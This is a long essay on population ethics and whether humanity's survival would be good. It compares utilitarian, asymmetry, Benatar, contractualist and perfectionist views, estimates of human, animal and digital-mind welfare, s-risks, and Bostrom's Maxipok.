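The choice of *c* could matter even more for digital minds. Robin Hanson has described an economy in which copies of human minds do most of the work, many of them existing only for the minutes or hours needed to finish a single task. If each copy counts as a person with a slightly positive life, a trillion of them would be a gain on the total view but a moral catastrophe if the critical level *c* is 4.

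### Averages

Average utilitarianism divides the sum of welfare by the number of people who ever live. Suppose the example's 100 people would join *N* others whose average welfare is *m*. The overall average changes by

**(*Nm* + 400)/(*N* + 100) − *m* = (400 − 100*m*)/(*N* + 100).**

This is positive if *m* is below 4, the average of the 100 new lives. Survival is therefore good on this view if future people will be better off on average than everyone else, and bad if they will be worse off. A critical level of *m* would give a result with the same sign.

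Variable-value theories multiply average wellbeing by a number that grows with the population, but ever more slowly and towards a limit. They resemble the total view when few people exist and the average view when many do. Since billions of people and far more animals have already lived, variable-value theories will usually agree with the average view about survival.

Parfit argued against the average view by imagining a world where sadistic tyrants make nearly everyone's life much worse than nothing. The tyrants would make any children suffer slightly less than their parents. Having children would raise the average, so the average view implies that it would be good. Most population ethicists think this is absurd, but Mogensen and colleagues found that non-philosophers are less sure. When comparing concrete populations, people tended to approve of adding miserable lives that raised the average.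 When asked the same question in abstract terms, they leaned slightly against it, with a mean answer of 3.31 on a scale where 4 meant neither good nor bad.

The average view also makes the value of our future depend on lives we can't affect. Most creatures with welfare that have lived on Earth were wild animals. If their average welfare was below zero, then on this view it could be good for humanity to survive even if future human lives would be slightly worse than nothing. And if life is common elsewhere in the universe, nobody could tell whether human extinction would be bad without knowing how well alien lives go.

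### Giving suffering more weight

Negative utilitarians rank outcomes by suffering alone. The ten bad lives contribute −50 and the happiness of the other 90 people doesn't count, so extinction is better. The figure would be lower if it included the pain within the good lives. In 1958 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart illustrated this implication with an imaginary weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Since everyone would otherwise suffer at least a little, a negative utilitarian should apparently want someone to use it.

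Smart's argument leaves out other animals, which might suffer more or less without us, so negative utilitarianism clearly favours only the end of all beings that can suffer. Few philosophers now accept it, but some defend a milder view called lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, on which some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. In reply to Mogensen, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* argues that this view need not favour extinction overall, because its supporters can combine it with other values. The reply adds that one can reasonably deny that extinction would be bad, especially if it happened because people chose not to have children. Mogensen takes arguments for extinction seriously, but concluded in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi and Wiblin that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

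Prioritarians count happiness as well as suffering, but they think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They add up *f*(*u*) for each person, where *f* rises with welfare but ever more slowly, and *f*(0) = 0. One such function is

***f*(*u*) = 5(1 − e^(−*u*/5)).**

A life at +5 then contributes about 3.16 and a life at −5 about −8.59. The total in the example is about +199, so survival is still better, but by about half as much as on the total view. With these two welfare levels, survival would be bad on this prioritarian view if more than about 27% of lives were bad, compared with more than half on the total view.

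Prioritarians reach the repugnant conclusion more easily than total utilitarians do, because each further improvement to a good life counts for less. With this function, six people at +1 are better than one person at +100. A function that levels off less sharply would require more people, but still fewer than total utilitarianism requires.

The table collects the results. The scales differ from view to view, so only the signs are comparable.

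| View | Calculation | Effect of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 90 × 5 − 10 × 5 | +400 |
| Critical level of 4 | 90 × 1 − 10 × 9 | 0 |
| Critical level of 5 | 90 × 0 − 10 × 10 | −100 |
| Average utilitarianism, if everyone else averages −1 | New average 4 exceeds −1 | Better |
| Average utilitarianism, if everyone else averages 6 | New average 4 is below 6 | Worse |
| Prioritarianism, with the function above | 90 × 3.16 − 10 × 8.59 | +199 |
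| Negative utilitarianism | −10 × 5 | −50 |

Egalitarians object to inequality itself, at least where people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. One way to measure how bad inequality is would be to add up the gaps between every pair of people. In the example, each of the 90 fortunate people is 10 points better off than each of the 10 unfortunate ones, so the gaps across these 900 pairs total 9,000. Extinction would prevent all of this inequality, and any larger population with the same mixture of lives would have more.

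That argument assumes that inequality is measured by adding up the gaps in welfare and that equality earns no credit. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius compares two people, one at welfare level 10 and one at 20, with a population of one person at 10 and 999 at 20. The larger population is far worse by the sum of gaps but better by the Gini coefficient, which divides that sum by the average welfare and by the square of the population. It also contains 498,501 pairs of equals, which Arrhenius thinks should count in its favour. Mogensen finds both assumptions credible. But egalitarians usually care about welfare too, so they can regret the inequality of a long future and still want that future to happen.

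### Does the procreation asymmetry favour extinction?

Many people would say that a couple should not have a child who would be miserable, but few think that a couple has a reason to have a child just because the child would be happy. The procreation asymmetry is the corresponding claim about outcomes, that adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson summarized the second half: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

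In 2004 the philosopher Nils Holtug argued that anyone who accepts the asymmetry should prefer extinction. The argument has four premises:

1. Adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse.
2. Adding a life worth living makes an outcome neither better nor worse.
3. If humanity continues, some future people will be miserable and the rest will have lives worth living.
4. A bad thing plus a neutral thing is bad overall.

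So it would be better for humanity to die out. The third premise is almost certainly true, and the fourth is so natural that it is easy to miss. But *Do not go gentle* (Mogensen 2021) argues that people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to reject the fourth premise. The reasoning adapts examples from *Should We Value Population?* (Broome 2005). In the table, a dash means that the person never exists.

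| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 5 | 5 | – |
| C | 5 | 6 | – |
| D | 5 | 1 | – |
| E | 4 | 4 | – |
| F | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| H | 6 | 1 | – |

B and C each add Ben to A with a life worth living, but C is plainly better than B, because it is better for Ben and no worse for Ann. B and C therefore cannot both be exactly as good as A. So if adding Ben is neutral in both cases, "neutral" has to mean that the outcomes with and without him are not equally good, yet neither is better. Broome compares this to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who could stay in France with his mother or leave to fight for the Free French. The values at stake were so different that perhaps neither option was better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

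The asymmetry implies that D is not worse than A. E is better than D, because the same two people exist, their total welfare is higher and they share it equally. So E is not worse than A, because if A were better than E, it would also be better than D. But E differs from A only in that Ann has lost a point, which is bad, and Ben exists, which is neutral. In this case, then, a bad thing and a neutral thing do not add up to something bad.

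F and G more closely resemble the choice between survival and extinction. F adds two people with lives barely worth living, so it is not worse than A. In G, Ben drops to −1 while Cal rises to 5. If Cal's gain is large enough to make G better than F, then G is not worse than A, even though it adds a miserable person as well as a happy one to A. Holtug's argument fails for the same reason.

Someone could hold that no gain to Cal can make up for giving Ben a life worse than nothing, and so refuse to accept that G is better than F. That position favours extinction, but it goes well beyond the asymmetry, which concerns adding people. F and G contain the same three people and differ only in how well their lives go.

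A neutral addition can also cancel something good, so this gives supporters of survival little comfort. In H, Ann's life is one point better than in A, and Ben is added at 1. B is better than H, since Ann and Ben are equally well off in B and have more welfare in total. By the asymmetry, B is not better than A, so H can't be better than A either. So even if the continuation of science and art is good and every future life will be worth living, people who accept the asymmetry can't conclude that survival would be better, because the neutral lives might cancel that good.

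Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" and thinks it leads to absurd results. Climate change will kill many people and change how many are born in every later generation. If these extra or missing lives are neutral in the greedy way, they may well cancel the badness of the deaths, and we could no longer say that climate change is bad. Broome therefore rejects the second premise, although he finds it very attractive. He thinks there can be at most one level of welfare at which adding a person is neutral. A couple might then make the world better by having a child, though Broome allows that they might do nothing wrong by not having one.

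Others, including the philosopher Johann Frick in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), keep the second premise and accept greedy neutrality. Frick holds that a person's welfare matters only if the person exists, which gives us reason to make people's lives go well but no reason to create them. Holtug's argument fails either way, because the examples that support critics of the fourth premise also show that its defenders must give up the second. Rejecting the asymmetry doesn't settle the value of survival, however. Frick notes that Broome leans towards thinking extinction would be bad but is not certain, because he does not yet know where the single neutral level lies.

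### Benatar's argument that it is better never to exist

In *Better Never to Have Been*, David Benatar (2006) applies a similar asymmetry within a single life. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy that absence, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. On this view, the pain in a life makes existing worse than never existing, and the pleasure doesn't make up for it, because someone who never existed would not have missed it. Since every life includes some pain, Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if there were no more people.

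Mogensen finds the same hidden premise in Benatar's argument. Benatar concludes from one bad feature and one neutral feature that existence is worse overall. The table shows a person's wellbeing in two periods of life.

| Life | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Never exists | – | – |
| Mild pleasure throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Bliss, then mild suffering | 5 | −1 |

Benatar accepts that a life with no pain at all would be no worse than never existing. But a life with mild suffering seems better than a painless one if it also has enough extra happiness to more than make up for the suffering. If so, that life can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it is ever worth undergoing some pain for the sake of greater happiness later, which is very hard to believe in cases like a visit to the dentist.

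Benatar supports the claim about pleasure by comparing a person who often falls ill but recovers quickly with one who can't recover quickly but never falls ill. The ability to recover is good for the first person but gives them no advantage over the second. Benatar thinks pleasure is similarly good for those who exist but no advantage over never existing. Benatar also distinguishes a life worth continuing from a life worth starting, so pleasure can justify some pain for a person who already exists. Both replies defend the idea that pleasure is no reason to start a life. However, a life with some pain may be better than a painless life that is no worse than never existing. Neither reply explains how the life with some pain could then be worse than never existing.

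Benatar also has a second argument, based on the quality of human lives. *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry* (Hallich, 2022) gives a qualified defence of the asymmetry and summarises this second argument as the claim that our lives are much worse than we think, because we systematically misjudge them. Magnusson (2019) rejects all three premises of the asymmetry argument and thinks Benatar's case depends mainly on the argument about quality. If Magnusson is right, the case for preferring non-existence depends on how bad human lives are, which is partly a question of evidence.

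### Valuing humanity itself

Some people want humanity to continue but do not aim for as many happy people as possible. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2012) described an attitude that could explain this. He thought we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something more valuable. For example, someone who loves a particular painting would not destroy it to make room for a slightly better one.

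Frick applies the idea to humanity, which he thinks is valuable in itself because of its intellectual, emotional and moral capacities. The right response to something valuable that can last includes caring whether it does. This explains why people might want humans to exist in a thousand years but not mind whether there are one billion or ten billion of them. It gives little guidance on how much to sacrifice for humanity's survival, and Frick deliberately leaves open how strong our reason to ensure that survival is.

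Frick combines this view with the asymmetry, but greedy neutrality makes that difficult. Even if humanity's continued existence is good in itself, the neutral lives that come with it could cancel that good. It is also unclear whether humanity deserves to be valued in this way. Mogensen cites Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust humanity had lost its worthy status and its end would not be a special tragedy. Anyone who wants to preserve valuable things as they are should also be dismayed by the species and ecosystems that people have destroyed.

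Fanciullo objects more broadly in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* that any extra value of this kind will inevitably conflict with the value of welfare. If future lives would be terrible, preserving humanity for its own sake would mean creating people to suffer for it. Frick accepts that the reason to preserve humanity gives way when the lives would be bad enough. The view therefore matters most when future lives would be good or middling, and we would still need to ask how good they would be.

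Perfectionists value excellence in art, science and other pursuits, whether or not it makes anyone happier. Parfit's appeal to the greater achievements still to come works if only the highest achievements count, since a longer history can't reduce the highest level reached. But the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that averaging is more plausible for excellence than for welfare. Mogensen gives the example of the film director Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now* in 1979. If excellence is averaged, a future of mediocre work could make human history worse, even if everyone in it were happy.

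### Reasons that come from the living and the dead

Extinction could also be bad because of its effect on people who already exist. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. In a second case, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler thinks many people would lose interest in their work, and that much of what we do would mean less to us if nobody came after us. A cancer researcher who expects a cure in fifty years would have little reason to continue, and it might seem pointless to write a novel or improve a school.

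If Scheffler is right, people who care only about the living still have a reason to want another generation, and that generation will have the same reason to want the next. But we know that life on Earth will end one day, and hardly anyone gives up their work because of it. Scheffler discusses the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, and admits it is puzzling why an end in the near future troubles us so much more than a distant one. The argument therefore supports avoiding extinction in the near future, but it can't by itself show that the next billion years have astronomical value, because it is based on the loss to people who would know the end was near.

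Scheffler later argued that other reasons to care about survival come from our love of humanity and our attachment to the things we value, which we want people to carry on. We can have these reasons without thinking that creating happy people makes the world better, but someone who didn't care about humanity would have less reason to preserve it.

Other writers appeal to the past. Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Our ancestors left us languages, medicine and institutions that we can't repay them for, so perhaps we should pass these on. Many of them also devoted their lives to work that later people would have to finish. But even if someone who inherits a house has a duty to look after it for the next owner, that doesn't obviously include a duty to have children so that there will be one. The hopes of the dead may also deserve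 some respect without obliging the living to make any sacrifice. To Jonathan Bennett, writing in 1978, humanity's adventure seemed worth continuing, but he regarded this as a personal preference that others need not share.

Contractualists judge an act by whether it can be justified to each person. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people would suffer pain or death, and they would suffer psychologically. Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because people who never exist cannot object and the loss of civilisation matters only through its effects on someone.

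On this view, how humanity ends matters a great deal. Killing everyone would be a terrible wrong to each victim, and making everyone infertile against their will would cause great distress. If everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, it would be hard to find any wrong. A total utilitarian who expected a good future would regard that peaceful ending as almost as great a loss as everyone being killed.

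In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) question whether contractualists have to exclude people who might never exist. They draw on Parfit's suggestion that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it is not better for them than never existing. Possible people might then have some claim on us, though not the same claim as people who already exist. Even then, the claims of 10¹⁶ possible people would not necessarily dominate every other concern. Scanlon compares individuals' objections one at a time rather than adding them together, so the size of the future would matter much less than it does on the total view.

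## Whether the good would outweigh the bad

On most of these views, the value of survival depends on how well future lives will go. Nobody can observe those lives, so people argue either from how humans and animals fare today or from what future people are likely to want and do.

### How humans and animals fare today

In the international survey that Mogensen cites, 83.6% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy. About 32% chose "very happy", rising to 67% in Mexico and 64% in Uzbekistan.

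People may exaggerate their happiness, and the survey doesn't show where a life stops being worth living. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill found only two small studies of that threshold. On a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction, people in Ghana and Kenya put it at 0.6, and people in Britain put it between 1 and 2. Average life satisfaction is well above both figures in nearly every country.

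In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that human welfare today is positive overall on a large majority of consequentialist views. But they cautioned that people may value a life that contains more suffering than happiness, and that the suffering of the worst off may be intense enough to outweigh the milder happiness of everyone else.

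Farmed animals outnumber people and probably fare much worse. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) puts the number killed each year at more than 100 billion. Green Queen reports that about 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, or 94% of all farmed animals if fish are included. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, which also counts shrimp and insects, estimates that people slaughtered about 1.6 trillion animals for food or feed in 2023 and projects 5.9 trillion for 2033. Insects account for about 4 trillion of the increase, although the plausible range for insects is 1.7 to 13.3 trillion. Slaughter figures also leave out animals that die before they reach slaughter age, including about half of farmed shrimp, according to Rethink Priorities' *Strategies for helping farmed shrimp*.

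Researchers disagree even about whether chickens on factory farms have lives worse than no life at all. Mogensen presents both sides for American broilers, which are chickens raised for meat. Herzog describes top-heavy birds that spend most of the day lying in dirty litter and develop blisters and sores. Norwood and Lusk reply that broilers have plenty of food and water and that only 5% die before slaughter, and they deny that broiler farms cause suffering on a large scale. But broilers live for only six or seven weeks, and at that death rate about a third would die within a year.

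There are far more wild animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that for every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. The main reason to think that most of them have bad lives is that many species produce enormous numbers of young. If a pair of fish produces a million eggs and the population stays stable, only about two will live to breed. Many of the others die soon after hatching, perhaps painfully. But such short lives leave little time for suffering, and many of the young may die before they can feel anything.

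The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that evolution tends to produce more suffering than enjoyment. In 2019, Groff and Ng found an error in the model behind that argument. The corrected model leaves open which of the two is greater.

Most wild animals would exist without us, so they affect the value of humanity's survival only through how we change their numbers and lives. According to figures Mogensen cites, populations of land vertebrates shrank by 28% on average over forty years. This decline counts in humanity's favour if the missing animals would have had bad lives, and against it if they would have had good ones. Taking wildlife to other planets would increase the number of animals, so the reverse would apply.

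### How the choice of weights changes the answer

Adding up all this welfare requires a weight for each kind of animal. One approach uses an animal's welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states it can experience, relative to a human's. *The scale of animal agriculture* uses such estimates from Rethink Priorities and gives a chicken a weight of 0.332. The 23.7 billion chickens alive at any time then count for as much as 7.9 billion humans, almost the number of people alive. If chickens' lives are as bad, relative to their range, as human lives are good, chicken farming alone nearly cancels out human happiness.

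Other weights give very different answers. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 220 million. The table shows how many animals there are per person after weighting. It uses Brauner and Grosse-Holz's lowest figure for insects and spiders and assumes each has 100,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fruit fly has.

| Weight of each animal | Farmed chickens per person | Insects and spiders per person |
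|---|---|---|
| Same as a human | 2.9 | 100 million |
| Square root of its neuron count relative to a human's | 0.15 | About 100,000 |
| Its neuron count relative to a human's | 0.007 | About 100 |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled what would happen if a civilisation like ours spread through space. The expected value was positive when they weighted beings by neuron count, because happy humans dominated the total, but negative when they used the square root of neuron count, because suffering wild animals did. At today's numbers, however, insects outweigh people even by neuron count. The positive result therefore probably depends on settlers taking far fewer animals per person than live on Earth today, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz think likely. They add that changes to several other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the sign.

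Better science could help with some of this, for example by showing which animals are conscious. But it couldn't settle how much a bee's pain matters compared with a person's, because that is partly an ethical question.

### Why the present is a weak guide

Even a perfect measure of present welfare would be weak evidence about the long future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that we would be extrapolating from 10,000 years of civilisation and 200 years of industry to perhaps 500 million years on Earth, and much longer elsewhere. People who made such a forecast in the past might not have known there were other worlds to settle, or considered that animals matter.

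Animal farming may not last. Plant-based or laboratory-grown meat could become cheaper than meat from animals, and people may come to care more about animals, as they have about other groups they once ignored. But meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years, and if the projection for insects is right, the number of farmed animals will be several times larger within a decade.

If digital minds ever outnumber biological ones, whether the good outweighs the bad will depend mainly on what the most powerful people or machines want and what they do to get it. We won't be able to infer much about it from human happiness or conditions on farms.

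### Progress and good intentions

Optimists often point to past progress. Most countries have abolished slavery and extended rights to women, and people are on average far healthier and richer than their ancestors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that violence has declined, but they acknowledge that reported happiness has hardly risen recently and that mental health problems have become more common.

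Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to treat past moral progress as weak evidence about the future. People with modern values will approve of the changes that led to those values. The changes may also have been an accident. If Germany had won the Second World War, today's values might be much more authoritarian, and the people who held them might call that progress. Liberal values may have spread because they helped industrial economies grow. If so, the pressure to adopt them could disappear once human labour has no economic value. People also change their values to avoid conflict. The Mormon Church renounced polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

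Some things have also become worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

Another argument for optimism doesn't require past trends to continue. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that people often do things because they are good for themselves or others, but seldom do things because they are bad, so people should tend to improve the world as they gain more power over it. MacAskill thinks that the worst possible future would be much more bad than the best would be good, but that the best is so much more likely that the future has a positive expected value. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, calls this conclusion speculative.

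Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare future people's values with those we would hold after ideal reflection. Future values might agree with ours, directly oppose them, or concern things we don't care about either way. Direct opposition seems unlikely because it is only one of a vast number of ways values could differ. They think the large majority of what people want for others is good, although some people are sadistic or bent on revenge. They also expect any civilisation that survives long enough to settle space to be fairly good at cooperating, which should reduce the harm its members do to one another.

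The argument is strongest when it compares deliberate good with deliberate evil, but many possible futures would be shaped mostly by people trying to do neither.

### Harm that nobody intends

Factory farming is the clearest example of harm without malice. Farmers and customers wanted cheap meat, and few of them wished to hurt animals. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think the resulting suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. If so, the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

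A simple calculation shows how this could happen on a larger scale. Suppose future people spend 10% of their resources on creating happiness and 0.1% on cruelty, with the other 89.9% going to purposes that have nothing to do with either. Let each unit of resources create 1 unit of value when people spend it on happiness and −1 when they spend it on cruelty. If the side effects of everything else do *s* units of harm per unit of resources, then

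**total value = 0.1 − 0.001 − 0.899*s*.**

This is negative if *s* is above about 0.11. Even though these people put a hundred times as much effort into kindness as into cruelty, their future is still bad if a unit of resources used for their other activities does more than about a ninth as much harm as a unit used for kindness does good.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that *s* should be small, because a mind designed for happiness should have far more happiness, for the same resources, than a mind designed for work would have of either happiness or suffering. They also argue that even slight concern for working minds could greatly improve their lives. But the first argument works only if somebody creates happy minds on a huge scale. If nobody does, side effects could determine whether the future is good.

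It also matters whether the beings who can suffer have power. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Forethought observes that chickens can't do this, and that some of the most important moral decisions ahead will affect beings who can't speak up for themselves either. History gives more reason for hope if nearly all beings who can suffer can also bargain, refuse or leave.

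### Digital minds

Digital minds could be extremely numerous because copying them would take few resources. People might create them to do jobs, take part in experiments or provide entertainment. Mogensen notes that they could have experiences that no biological mind can have, so they might make the future much better or much worse than we can infer from animals.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several ways society could mistreat digital minds. The law might treat them as ordinary software that owners may use however they like. Companies might run a mind for one task and then shut it down, which could mean death on an enormous scale if ending such a mind is bad in itself. People might also persuade themselves that digital minds are mere tools because it is convenient to believe so. A mind might even enjoy its servitude because its designers made it that way. Such a life could contain plenty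 of pleasure, so whether it would be bad depends on whether pleasure is all that matters.

There are also reasons to hope that digital minds would have good lives. Animals evolved to feel pain because it helped them survive and reproduce, but a designer could build a mind that felt less pain, or none. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that creators with any moral concern for such minds would probably prefer them to have good lives. However, the creators might not know which systems could feel anything. Distress might also be useful for some tasks, and competition could then favour people who didn't mind causing it.

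Forethought suggests that trade could protect digital minds even if most people cared little about them. If decent treatment cost little, the minority who cared could pay everyone else to provide it, much as someone today can buy a caged bird to set it free. This would work only if the minority had something to offer and the law allowed the bargain. It could also fail if a small group controlled everything, because that group might include nobody who cared.

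### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Some writers fear that the future could bring suffering far beyond anything in history. Tomasik (2011) argues in *Risks of astronomical future suffering* that space settlement would probably increase total suffering. Since many people want humanity to spread through space anyway, Tomasik recommends trying to make that future good instead of opposing it.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an event that would cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". The rest of the future could still be wonderful. In their example, an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, so the event is not an existential catastrophe, but it involves far more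 suffering than humans have ever experienced.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* classifies these risks by cause. Suffering could be an unintended result of pursuing some large goal, be inflicted deliberately, or come from natural processes. An AI that was indifferent to suffering might cause the first kind. Althaus and Gloor imagine such an AI running fleets of worker robots or simulating the Earth's past for research, where some of the robots or simulated minds would suffer.

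Althaus and Gloor accept that each such scenario may be unlikely, but argue that the chance of at least one happening could be fairly high. If there were 20 independent scenarios with a 2% chance each, the chance that at least one would happen is

**1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.**

By the same reasoning, an indifferent AI might also create happy minds by accident. Althaus and Gloor reply that our idea of a good life is complicated, so more arrangements of matter would produce strong suffering than something we value highly. This claim is hard to check, since most arrangements of matter produce no experience at all.

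They also suspect that people underestimate these risks because horrors are unpleasant to think about and hopeful projects are more motivating. This is a good reason to examine the subject carefully, but it is not evidence that the horrors will happen, and people can also be biased towards gloom.

People could use threats to exploit others' compassion. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, Alice may use the resources for things he thinks worthless. Forethought argues that, on theories that give bad things much more weight than good ones, using even a small share of future resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value. On some theories, the future would then probably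 be worse than nothing.

Binding agreements or laws might prevent such threats, but Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a system that reliably did so. It also says it has not studied the problem closely, and that little public research exists because discussing threats can make them more likely. Outsiders therefore have little evidence about how likely anyone is to carry out threats on that scale.

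Wanting to prevent such disasters doesn't require giving suffering special weight. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues that many moral views could share this aim.

### Are the worst experiences more intense than the best?

Many people would refuse an hour of the worst torture even if the reward were many hours of bliss. This may be because evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. One serious injury can end an animal's chance of reproducing again, while a single meal or mating rarely helps it as much as such an injury harms it.

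Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest this explanation but point out that it doesn't apply to minds that people design. Nobody knows whether bliss as intense as the worst agony is possible, or whether it would take more resources to produce.

Even when pleasure and pain are equally intense, people may not think they matter equally. MacAskill cites a 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues in which people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that this result comes from only one question. Elsewhere in the study, people thought on average that a life or a population needed considerably more happiness than suffering to be worthwhile, even if the two were equally intense.

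The next table returns to the earlier calculation, in which people spend 10% of their resources on happiness and 0.1% on cruelty. It shows the total value for different amounts of harm from side effects. Each column assumes a different ratio of the harm from a unit of resources spent on cruelty to the good from a unit spent on happiness.

| Harm from side effects (*s*) | Equally bad | 50 times as bad | 100 times as bad |
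|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.041 | −0.009 |
| 0.2 | −0.081 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

Whether the good would outweigh the bad depends on facts about how people will spend their resources and how intense the resulting experiences will be. It also depends on a value judgment about how much happiness makes up for a given amount of agony.

### What people expect

Randle and Eckersley surveyed the public in the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. According to Reason's *The End of Doom*, 54% saw a risk of at least 50% that our way of life would end within a hundred years, and about 25% thought human extinction was that likely. These answers concern whether civilisation will last, so they don't show whether people expect life to be good if it does.

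People seem to consider the quality of the future when they judge how bad extinction would be. According to an abstract Pablo shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schubert, Caviola and Faber found that people do not usually see extinction as uniquely bad, partly because they focus on the immediate deaths, but that they do if it means losing a utopian future.

Optimists and pessimists who have studied the question agree more than their conclusions suggest. Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and plausibly much more, if extreme happiness counts as much as extreme suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think settling space has positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on views that focus strongly on preventing suffering. MacAskill's estimate is also positive. Forethought reports that he now puts the expected value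 of the future, given survival, at 5% to 10% of what it could be, up from less than 1% in 2022.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what Althaus and Gloor call the "normative exchange rate", meaning how much happiness is needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. Someone who requires a ratio of 2 to 1 should welcome a future with ten times as much happiness as suffering, but someone who requires 100 to 1 should not. People also disagree about what the actual ratio will be. Some effective altruists have privately suggested a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor consider far too confident given how little anyone knows.

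A positive expected value doesn't mean the future will probably be good. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future worth 1,000, a 60% chance of one worth −10 and a 30% chance of one worth nothing. The expected value is 94, but a bad future is six times as likely as a good one. Althaus and Gloor think the real prospects may be somewhat like this, because in their view most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios that contain vast amounts of it.

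Someone who expects humanity's future to be bad need not prefer extinction, because whatever replaced humanity might be worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that a future shaped by aliens or a new species would probably be worse by the values we would hold after reflection. Suppose humanity's future is worth −10, a replacement's is worth −20, and a future with neither is worth 0. If the chance of a replacement is 30%, extinction has an expected value of −6, which is better than survival. If the chance is 60%, the expected value is −12, which is worse than survival.

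## Securing survival or improving the future

If the future has positive expected value, people can raise that value in two ways. They can make survival more likely, or they can make a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is if no existential catastrophe happens. Bostrom proposed a rule called Maxipok, which favours survival. Under this rule, anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it only as a rule of thumb.

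Maxipok makes most sense if nearly all likely futures fall into two clusters, one almost worthless and the other almost as good as possible. The only useful thing anyone can do then is shift probability from the first cluster to the second. Bostrom accepted that the idea of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against both Maxipok and the two-cluster assumption, which it calls Dichotomy.

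### A safer world that is worth less

Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing special, and *K* the average value of the future if we avoid one. Some action changes these to *P*′ and *K*′. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action adds

**gain = (*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*).**

The first term is the value of the extra safety, and the second is the value of the trajectory change.

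MacAskill and Assadi imagine that small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also make authoritarian rule permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times. With *K* set at 1, the gain is

**0.01 × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.**

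Following maxipok means choosing the world government even though it makes the prospect worse. The world government would improve the prospect if the risk were above 5%. It would also do so if the 1% risk returned every century and only the world government could prevent it, because the total risk over six centuries would be about 6%.

### Are there only two kinds of future?

Bostrom himself suggested, in defence of Dichotomy, that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. If so, a civilisation that achieved 1% of the possible value would probably end up achieving 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.

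In a more careful version of this defence, people's desire for private comforts levels off as they get richer, but their desire to do good may not. Extremely rich people might therefore spend nearly everything on doing good, even if they cared about it only slightly. MacAskill and Assadi agree that most resources would end up going towards desires that never level off. But those desires need not be for doing good, since someone could also have an endless desire to collect galaxies or build temples to a favourite god.

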